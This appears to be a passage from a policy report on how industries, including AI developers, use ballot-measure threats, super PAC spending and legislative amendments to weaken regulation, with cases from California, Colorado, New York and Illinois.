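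"They were waiting for us to blink and we didn't," said Douglas Saeltzer, who led the trial lawyers' association, in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blesses Uber ballot measure truce*. Uber would probably dispute that, but the terms suggest that the lawyers' matching fund and rival measure won them a good deal.

Hospitals and health care unions also withdrew rival measures that week. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association dropped its initiative on local taxes after legislators agreed to put a narrower one on the ballot, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The narrower measure would require a two-thirds vote for special taxes that citizens propose, similar to part of what the soda industry threatened eight years earlier.

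The union behind the billionaire tax was less successful. It offered to accept a 2% tax instead of 5%, but Newsom, who already had powerful allies against the tax, refused, and the measure stayed on the ballot.

### The oil referendum that won almost nothing

Oil companies had much less bargaining power in 2024. SB 1137, a 2022 law, banned new wells within 3,200 feet of homes, schools and hospitals. The California Independent Petroleum Association suspended the law by qualifying a referendum against it, but withdrew the petition on June 27, 2024, without winning a repeal or a replacement. The ban then took effect.

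The association had raised about $20 million. Wes Venteicher of Politico reported that about $14 million of this was in loans and had gone unspent for more than a year. However, CalMatters' *Controversial measure overturning oil well restrictions won't be on California ballot* reported that the industry had spent $20 million on signatures alone. Supporters of the ban had raised nearly $30 million and were already advertising. In a January poll, only 20% of respondents wanted to get rid of the law.

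Assembly member Isaac Bryan had also introduced a bill to fine companies $10,000 a day for operating low-production wells near homes. He agreed to limit it to one oil field in Los Angeles County, which seems to have been the industry's only gain from the talks. Bryan said the association got very little. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the association did not claim otherwise. It announced that it would sue instead of seeking a vote, because the legislature would probably pass "other similar bills" if voters overturned the challenged law.

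The referendum did delay the law for about a year and a half, and permits to work on existing wells near homes reportedly increased in the meantime. By June 2024 the industry had only about four months of delay left to bargain with. The federal government has since challenged the ban, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

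### When a threat is credible

Legislators have no reason to make concessions if an initiative's sponsor would lose money by going to a vote. Suppose AI developers qualify an initiative to replace SB 53's requirements with a short annual statement and bar the legislature from requiring more. The figures below are invented and assume that winning would save the developers $250 million in future costs.

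| | Good polls | Poor polls | Good polls, well-funded opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Expected savings | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the campaign | $60 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| Expected result of going to a vote | $40 million gain | $10 million loss | $20 million loss |

The table leaves out the roughly $10 million for signatures because the developers have already spent it before bargaining. With good polls and weak opposition, they should refuse any bill worth less than $40 million to them. Legislators who think the public would lose as much as the developers gained face an expected loss of $100 million from a vote, so they would prefer any bill that costs the public less. A deal worth $70 million, perhaps a long delay to any future audit rule, would suit both sides and spare them the cost of a campaign.

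In the other two columns the threat is a bluff, and legislators should refuse to give in, as they did with the oil companies. But they can't see the developers' estimates. A company that expects to lose might still spend $10 million on signatures to scare legislators into passing a bill worth $40 million to it. Independent polling and early pledges of money to defend the law would help legislators judge the risk.

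The numbers also depend on what each side would do next. If the developers expect, as the oil companies did, that the legislature would respond to a defeat by passing stricter rules, winning is worth less to them. The legislature could respond that way to a plain repeal of SB 53, but not to the initiative in the example.

A sponsor can also threaten a ballot measure unrelated to its complaint, as the soda companies did. An AI developer that wants to change SB 53 could threaten a measure on taxes or budgets if legislators would fear it more than a direct attack on the law. OpenAI has put $10 million behind a California initiative on children's chatbots, so the industry is familiar with the process.

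A deal to withdraw an AI ballot measure would produce an ordinary statute, which the legislature could later change by majority vote. In that respect, it would be less dangerous to SB 53 than a successful initiative. But the ban on local soda taxes suggests that the legislature may not use that power, especially if the industry can threaten another measure.

Groups that had something to bargain with got better terms. The trial lawyers had their own measure, which they could withdraw, the fast-food unions had bills moving through the legislature, and the defenders of the drilling ban had money and advertisements ready. Health groups had none of these in 2018 and could only object to the soda deal afterwards. SB 53's supporters would be in the same position if they had raised no money by the time a developer qualified a measure in the spring of 2028.

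## What has AI money achieved in ballot campaigns and elections so far?

No AI company has yet put a measure before California's voters. OpenAI drafted an initiative for the November 2026 ballot but paused the campaign before it qualified. The industry and its critics spent far more on candidates. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 congressional races in 2026 (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). None of this money went to repealing a frontier AI law, so it offers only indirect evidence of how a repeal campaign would go.

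### The AI initiatives filed for 2026

Sponsors filed five AI initiatives with California's attorney general in late 2025, all of them listed in Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). None proposed to repeal SB 53, and none reached the ballot.

| Filed | Sponsor | Main proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 22 | Common Sense Media | Keep minors off certain chatbots, ban phones during the school day and set damages for harm to children | Merged with OpenAI's measure in January 2026 |
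| December 1 | Alexander Oldham | A state commission to license AI companies and limit new capabilities | Oldham withdrew it on February 26, 2026 |
| December 1 | Alexander Oldham | A commission to approve AI companies' plans for serving the public | Oldham withdrew it on February 26, 2026 |
| December 1 | Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | A board that could reverse a research charity's conversion into a business | Did not qualify |
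| December 5 | OpenAI | Tell minors that a chatbot is AI and require a plan for preventing suicide and self-harm | OpenAI paused the merged version |

CalMatters reported that Common Sense Media filed its measure soon after Newsom vetoed a similar bill the group had written. OpenAI's reply closely matched SB 243, which Newsom had signed in October. That law already required chatbot companies to have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to an AI.

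OpenAI's measure would therefore have changed little on its own, but two of its clauses could have blocked stricter rules. Like Common Sense Media's measure, it had a competing-measure clause, which covered every other AI safety measure on the ballot, not just those on chatbots. If Oldham's licensing commission had also passed, but with fewer votes, OpenAI could have argued that its measure on children's chatbots cancelled a licensing system for the whole industry.

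The other clause required a two-thirds vote of each house to amend the law, while Common Sense Media's version required only a simple majority. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called OpenAI's initiative "deceptive," according to ArcaMax.

### The merged chatbot measure

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a single initiative, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the two sides did not want to "confuse voters with competing measures" (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI accepted yearly independent audits of child safety, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and a duty to estimate users' ages. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

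The merged measure kept OpenAI's two-thirds rule, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. OpenAI also seems to have kept legal control of the measure. The petition that the attorney general cleared for signatures on February 10 had the same number as the one OpenAI's lawyer filed in December, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*.

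Padilla welcomed the merger but wanted legislators to handle the issue. He thought the measure would amend the state constitution, as CalMatters reported, and so would be very hard to update. The attorney general titled it an initiative statute, so legislators could have changed it more easily than he feared.

Other child safety groups objected to the measure's substance. Two of them wrote to legislators that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and cover only "severe harms," according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The measure's definition of severe harms left out emotional distress. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, one of the two groups, also complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI. He suspected that the two-thirds rule attracted the company because it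 would make it harder for legislators to respond to new dangers.

OpenAI soon paused the campaign while legislators worked on a bill, but it did not withdraw the petition or close its committee, which held $10 million. More than two dozen organizations asked it to do both, according to *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*, a Decrypt story reprinted by MEXC. They wrote in a letter that future amendments would have to meet standards such as supporting "economic progress," and that families could not sue under the measure. Adam Billen of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called the initiative "a threat they're leaving on the table."

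The threat was affordable, because OpenAI's $10 million could have paid for the whole petition drive. Initiative sponsors in California spent an average of $15.08 per required signature in 2024, according to Ballotpedia. At that price, the 546,651 signatures needed to put a statute on the 2026 ballot would have cost about $8.2 million.

But once the signature deadlines passed in the spring, OpenAI could no longer reach the 2026 ballot, and legislators could finish their bill without that threat. They passed SB 1119, which requires AI companies to determine users' ages and give parents tools to limit children's use. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reported that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak with the governor about the legislation the week before it passed. On September 10, Newsom signed a package of child safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions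 (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The initiative also included age checks and parental controls, so OpenAI may have influenced SB 1119, or it may have agreed in January to what legislators were going to require anyway. The company did not get its two-thirds rule, because the bill is an ordinary statute.

### Stricter initiatives without money

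Oldham's proposals would have gone much further than SB 53. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, a company would have had to notify an AI safety commission before expanding what its AI systems could do, and the commission could have limited the expansion if it found the company's safety plan inadequate. The plan would also have had to address job losses and loss of human control.

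Oldham had worked for his family's boat charter business and described himself as a "nobody," according to SFist (2026). OpenAI asked the state's campaign finance regulator to investigate his connections to the tech industry, and questioned whether he had ties to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which had filed its measure on the same day. Oldham said he had never heard of the coalition. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said it had no part in the measures and opposed them, and objected to what it called "a personal attack on one of our employees." Oldham then dropped both proposals, saying he had been naive to try.

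The coalition's own measure targeted OpenAI, which had restructured from a nonprofit into a more conventional company. The measure's sponsor, Poornima Ramarao, is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who died in 2024. The coalition published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires to fund the campaign.

Neither sponsor had the money to collect signatures, which may explain their defeat better than OpenAI's complaint does. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that only about one in 15 California proposals has become law since 1911.

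### Who pays for the AI super PACs

Companies and investors on both sides of the regulation debate have set up political networks, and so have some AI workers. The table's figures come from Jenkins (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, unless the text below gives another source.

| Network | Main known funders | Reported size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg Brockman | More than $140 million | One national framework instead of state rules |
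| Public First | Anthropic | $80 million by June 2026 | Keep state laws unless federal safeguards are adequate |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million | Elect state candidates friendly to AI |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $10 million | Support candidates for California's legislature |
| Guardrails Alliance | Current and former OpenAI employees, union members and others | No total reported | Oppose Leading the Future |

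Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan. The network has announced a total of $140 million, including its affiliated groups (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). It spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker.

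Public First formed a few months later to counter it. Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead its nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic had given $40 million by August, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections. That condition may have little practical effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other costs and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

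Public First also makes it more likely that someone would pay to defend SB 53 against an initiative. Its largest donor, Anthropic, is one of the few companies the law regulates and endorsed SB 53 in 2025. But defenders would depend heavily on Anthropic, which could decide that a federal standard or a lighter state law suited it better.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose its most prominent target, Alex Bores, because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, as a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in June would effectively decide the winner.

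The network spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and groups that favored regulation spent about $19 million for him. Counts of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. Fortune (2026) put the total from both sides at $27 million. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who won the five-person race with 39% of the vote.

The industry did not get a friendlier member of Congress from the result. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

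Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He also pointed out that the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Josh Vlasto, one of its founders, said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin's argument is plausible, but $19 million of advertising supporting Bores could also explain his rise in the polls, so we can't tell from this race what effect the attacks had.

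The network may have wanted to deter other legislators as much as to beat Bores. Few state legislators could expect $19 million in outside help if an industry group attacked them, so some may think twice about sponsoring a strict AI bill before running for higher office. Two races in 2026 suggest that the risk is not prohibitive:

- Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had sponsored an AI transparency bill in Utah's House and resisted White House pressure to drop it, won his race for the state Senate in June. He had campaigned against AI super PAC money.
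- La Shawn Ford, an Illinois state representative who had supported state regulation of AI and cryptocurrency, won a Democratic primary for Congress in March, Fortune (2026) reported. Crypto groups had spent $2.5 million against him.

### How safe seats inflate a win rate

By July, 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries had taken place had won. Candidates backed by Public First had won 10 of 11 races, losing only Bores's, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can choose candidates who were going to win anyway.

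Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that AI groups took as their model, shows how large the effect can be. A spokesman claimed wins in 86 of the 93 races where it spent money in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were:

| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
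| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake would still have won 80% of its races if it had lost all 18 competitive ones. Its win rate also doesn't account for how much it spent on each race, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

The AI networks also preferred safe seats, particularly in the fall. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

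Members of Congress may remember who spent money to support them, and those from safe seats have the same vote on overriding state AI laws as those from close districts. Spending on safe candidates can therefore influence policy, even though a low win rate in competitive races shows that the money changed few results.

### The November results

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted 12 competitive federal races with crypto or AI money that news organizations had called by the morning after the election. The side the industries backed lost nine. These results are stronger evidence about crypto than about AI, because $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side went to a single crypto campaign against Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

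AI groups had spent money in nine of the 12 races. White's figures for those nine are below.

| Race | AI group | Its choice | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | Nearly $4.1 million | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
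| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | $263,000 | Won |
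| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned against left-wing politicians who would regulate it. Two smaller pro-regulation groups were also on the winning side in November. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout. You Can Push Back, with money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel win the Democratic nomination in Colorado.

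The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. Stan put the spending at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White did. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the industry's support to attack her, calling her "Data Center Darline."

Party explains much of this record. Every losing candidate in the table's first seven rows was a Republican, and Democrats won control of Congress that night. A Republican in Alabama backed by pro-regulation money also lost. A few million dollars was not enough to save these candidates in a bad year for their party, but we can't tell from the results how many votes the AI money gained or lost.

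Ballot measures on data centers provide more direct evidence of how voters felt. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, Stan reported. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also concluded that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. People may object to a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without caring about safety plans for frontier models. Still, a company that sponsored a repeal of SB 53 would be asking many of the same people for their votes.

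The two networks interpreted the year differently. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although it had lost its own most expensive race. In the spring, Leading the Future had advertised its string of primary wins, and Fox News reported its plans to spend in more Republican districts. By October, even Altman, one of the industry's leaders, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate campaign spending, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and the threat of losing their jobs.

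### State legislative races in California and Illinois

The elections that matter most for the survival of SB 53 and SB 315 are those for the legislatures that could repeal or amend them. Leading the Future has mostly stayed out of those races. The 18 state legislative candidates it had endorsed by August were all Republicans, running in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. None of those states had a frontier AI law, though legislators in Michigan and Utah had proposed one.

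Meta has focused more on the states. Its $65 million was $45 million for the committee American Tech Excellence and $20 million for META California. Both were dormant in June, according to the unsigned tracker, which recorded only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees. Meta also funds Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois and Forge the Future in Texas. By August, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large tech companies, had counted more than $20 million in AI money in state races, mostly from Meta and Google.

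Meta's California committee and California Leads together had $30 million available. That is $300,000 for each of the 100 legislative seats on the 2026 ballot, or $1.5 million for each of the 20 extra Assembly votes that a full repeal of SB 53 would have needed. That is a lot for a state legislative race, but electing a few members who would oppose new audit rules would cost less and be more useful to the companies.

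The candidates' results are much less clear than those in the federal races. White's tracker covers only federal elections, and the Tech Oversight Project's library collects advertisements, not results. The Bloomberg columnist Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California*, called the June primary a "very bad night" for the tech industry, which had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to reshape the state's government. She was writing about tech money in general, including efforts to weaken labor unions. Her column also appeared two days after the vote, before all the ballots had been counted.

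The laws passed since are a better indication of what the money achieved. AI groups spent heavily on Illinois's March 2026 primaries, mostly on seats in Congress. Less than four months later, the governor signed SB 315, including the audit requirement that the industry's trade groups had opposed. California passed its new rules for children's chatbots a few months after its June primary. Campaign money did not prevent either law, although each had support from at least one large AI company or a well-known child safety group.

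The networks also have money left for 2028. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, about twice the cost of gathering signatures for a California initiative. The campaign itself would need much more, as the spending on Proposition 40 showed. An initiative would also force the industry to talk about AI. Most of the advertisements in the Tech Oversight Project's library don't mention it, because a super PAC that backs a candidate can talk about taxes or immigration instead. A campaign to repeal SB 53 could focus on jobs or paperwork, but voters would still see from the ballot title that the measure was about AI safety.

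## How do legislatures weaken laws after passing them?

Companies that want to avoid a public fight over AI safety can ask legislators to change the law. An ordinary bill needs no petition, ballot title or advertising, and few voters hear about it. Legislators have at least five ways to weaken a law, and they can combine several in one bill.

| Method | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The duties start later | Colorado postponed its 2024 AI Act twice |
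| Narrower definitions | Fewer companies or events count | New York cut most of the incidents that developers would have had to report |
| Smaller penalties | Breaking the law costs less | Illinois limited damages for misuse of fingerprints and face scans in 2024 |
| Starved budget | The agency can't enforce the law | Missouri legislators refused in 2021 to fund a Medicaid expansion that voters had approved |
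| Full repeal | The law disappears | South Dakota repealed a voter-approved ethics law in 2017 |

Withholding funding attracts the least notice, because the statute stays the same and legislators only have to leave out a line of spending. Missouri's supreme court ordered the state's Medicaid expansion to go ahead after legislators withheld funding, but voters had put that program in the state constitution. SB 53 has no constitutional protection, and California's Department of Justice has already told legislators that it can't absorb the cost of enforcing it.

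### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

The history of Colorado's SB 24-205 is the closest precedent for what a state legislature does to an AI law that the industry dislikes, although it was not a frontier AI law. It covered AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home, and placed duties on both the developers of those systems and the businesses that use them.

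Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2024 but sent legislators a letter expressing concern that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), he told reporters he was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to improve it.

Business groups had wanted Polis to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told him that legislators had rushed it through without studying its effects. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the definition of AI could cover all software. It also objected that rejected applicants could appeal any decision they disliked, because they couldn't know whether discrimination had caused it. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) also lists venture capitalists among the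 critics.

The industry was divided, however. Workday, which sells hiring software, congratulated Polis on the law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the law's enforcement provisions were very weak and said the law originated in model legislation written by a human resources technology company.

Soon after the signing, Polis and two other officials promised in a joint letter to revise the law, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. The other two were Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law. Companies did not have to comply for more than another year and a half.

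#### The postponement

Legislators failed to agree on changes to the AI law in their 2025 regular session. Polis put it on the agenda again that August, in a special session called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. The law's cost to the state became an argument for delay. The budget director estimated it at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis put it at up to $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

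Negotiators seemed to have a deal on a Sunday night, but it had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez then dropped his thirteen-page rewrite and changed only the law's start date, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The delay passed the House 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Democrats cast 15 of the 17 votes against the bill to protest the delay. Representative Brianna Titone, who took her name off the bill, blamed large technology companies for refusing to accept any liability.

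The delay to Colorado's AI Act gave the law's opponents another legislative session and spared businesses from setting up compliance programs that might have made the law seem normal. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* argued at the time that the industry had not really won because the law's substance was intact, but it stayed intact for less than nine months.

#### The 2026 replacement

In October 2025 Polis formed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders, which negotiated in private for about six months and drafted the proposal that became SB 26-189. Rodriguez introduced the bill on May 1, 2026, and the legislature gave it final approval on May 12, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it two days later.

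The bill repealed the 2024 provisions and replaced them with narrower ones. The table combines the legislature's summary with two accounts of the old law, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that wanted strict rules.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI systems | Developers and users must take reasonable care to avoid it | No such duty, though older discrimination laws still apply |
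| Assessing risks | Users must run a risk program and assess each system's impact | No such duty |
| Reports to the attorney general | Companies must report known or foreseeable discrimination | No such duty, but companies keep records for three years |
| Notice to consumers | Detailed notices and explanations | Notice that a system is in use, and a plain explanation within 30 days of a decision against the consumer |
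| Appeals | Consumers can appeal a decision against them | Consumers can request human review and correct false data |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, who until 2030 must give companies 60 days to fix a problem that can be fixed |
| Start | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Legislators said the first law did not work. Rodriguez called it "pretty aggressive" and said he had been a little ahead of his time, CBS News reported. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a co-sponsor of the replacement, argued that developers should explain their systems to the businesses using them rather than to the attorney general. Weiser had also considered parts of the 2024 law unworkable, according to *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, an article in The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

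The complaint about drafting was probably sincere, since the ACLU of Colorado supported the new bill alongside the Chamber. But legislators could have tightened a vague definition without dropping the duty to assess a system's impact. The state labor federation told a House committee that the bill did not properly protect workers, and unsuccessfully asked sponsors to remove the 60-day cure period. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, and promised to return with a stronger one.

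A lawsuit added to the pressure to scale back Colorado's 2024 AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join the case, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Even if legislators had kept the law, it might never have taken effect.

The industry kept asking for more time after it won the rewrite. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber asked the attorney general to wait at least twelve months after publishing his final rules before applying them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Unless the office changes its position, the replacement law will start on January 1.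 Companies never had to comply with the original (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

Colorado's law was easier to attack than SB 53 is because it affected employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals in every legislator's district, while SB 53 puts its full duties on a few very large companies. SB 53 has also been in force since January 2026, so its opponents can no longer argue for postponing it before anyone has complied.

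### How Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act much closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it the next year, a change known as a chapter amendment. Governors have strong bargaining power in these talks because overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

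Hochul's opening proposal was almost identical to SB 53, and the sponsors, Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, initially could not accept it. She treated it as her best offer, and the talks seemed to reach a stalemate, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors eventually won back some of their provisions.

The middle column below comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill the legislature passed. The last column comes from the amending bill, S 8828, also published by the Senate.

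| Clause | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if training cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Not forbidden |
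| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Must follow the company's own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| Stolen or leaked model weights | Reportable if they show a greater risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Failed safety controls | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable mainly if harm follows or the model deceives its developer |
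| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney general can seek them | Not listed among the remedies |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

Switching from spending to revenue excludes developers that have raised billions from investors but sell little. City & State New York noted that it would also leave out companies in countries such as China that tend to have lower revenue. The change to reportable incidents may matter more. A company that discovered hackers had copied its best model would have had 72 hours to tell the state if the theft showed a greater risk of critical harm. Now the company usually doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt.

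Some amendments made the law stronger. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Gounardes got "approach" changed to "handle" in the section on safety plans and secured a requirement to describe measures in detail. Large developers must send New York's new oversight office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office can also write rules, so it could restore some of the lost duties by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that California's law gives its agency no comparable rulemaking power.

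Hochul justified the changes in her signing memorandum by writing that the bill imposed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable objection to the release ban, since a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't explain a tenfold cut in penalties. Hochul also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and this explains more of the changes. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pressed her for weaker terms. Matching California also meant lighter duties, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying changed.

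The rewrite also shows how one state's weak law can lead another state to weaken its own. Once SB 53 existed, Hochul could present its terms as a national standard rather than as a concession to the companies. Anyone who wants to remove Illinois's audit requirement, which neither California nor New York has copied, can now make the same argument.

### Illinois cut damages after courts multiplied them

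Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue a company that collects their data without consent for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act attracted little attention until workers began suing employers that used fingerprint scanners as time clocks. In 2022 a federal jury found that the railroad BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. The judge later threw out the award, and the two sides settled for less. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held 4 to 3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that its liability to about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion.

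Under that ruling, a worker who scanned a finger at the start and end of 250 shifts could claim $500,000 for one year of negligent violations (500 scans at $1,000 each). The court noted that trial judges could award less and suggested that legislators clarify what they had meant.

Illinois legislators weakened the state's biometric privacy law in 2024 by changing how violations are counted. SB 2979, which Governor Pritzker signed that August, treats repeated scans of the same person by the same method as one violation with one recovery. A worker whose employer negligently scanned her fingerprint 500 times without consent could previously have claimed up to $500,000, but can now collect at most $1,000. Illinois kept the consent rule, the right to sue and the dollar amounts per violation.

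Supporters of the bill argued that the court's reading could bankrupt employers over a missing consent form, even if nobody had misused the data. Business groups had asked for changes for years, but they succeeded only after a court ruling produced a liability figure that few legislators would defend.

SB 53 and its counterparts are unlikely to provoke the same reaction, because private citizens can't sue under them and fines are capped per violation. But adding large damages later without capping the total would be risky, because a single extreme award could persuade even a law's supporters to cut it back.

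### Laws that voters had passed

Legislatures also undo laws that voters adopted by initiative. California's constitution makes this difficult, but many initiative states let legislators amend or repeal a voter-approved statute with an ordinary bill. In 2016, citizens put 76 measures on state ballots, the most in a decade. The next year, legislators changed or scrapped several of those that passed (Stateline, 2017).

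The clearest case was South Dakota's Initiated Measure 22, which passed in November 2016 with about 52% of the vote. It limited gifts from lobbyists, tightened campaign finance rules, created an ethics commission and gave voters publicly funded credits to donate to candidates. Republican legislators sued, and a judge blocked the measure in December. The legislature repealed it in February 2017, using an emergency clause that, like California's urgency clause, prevented a referendum on the repeal.

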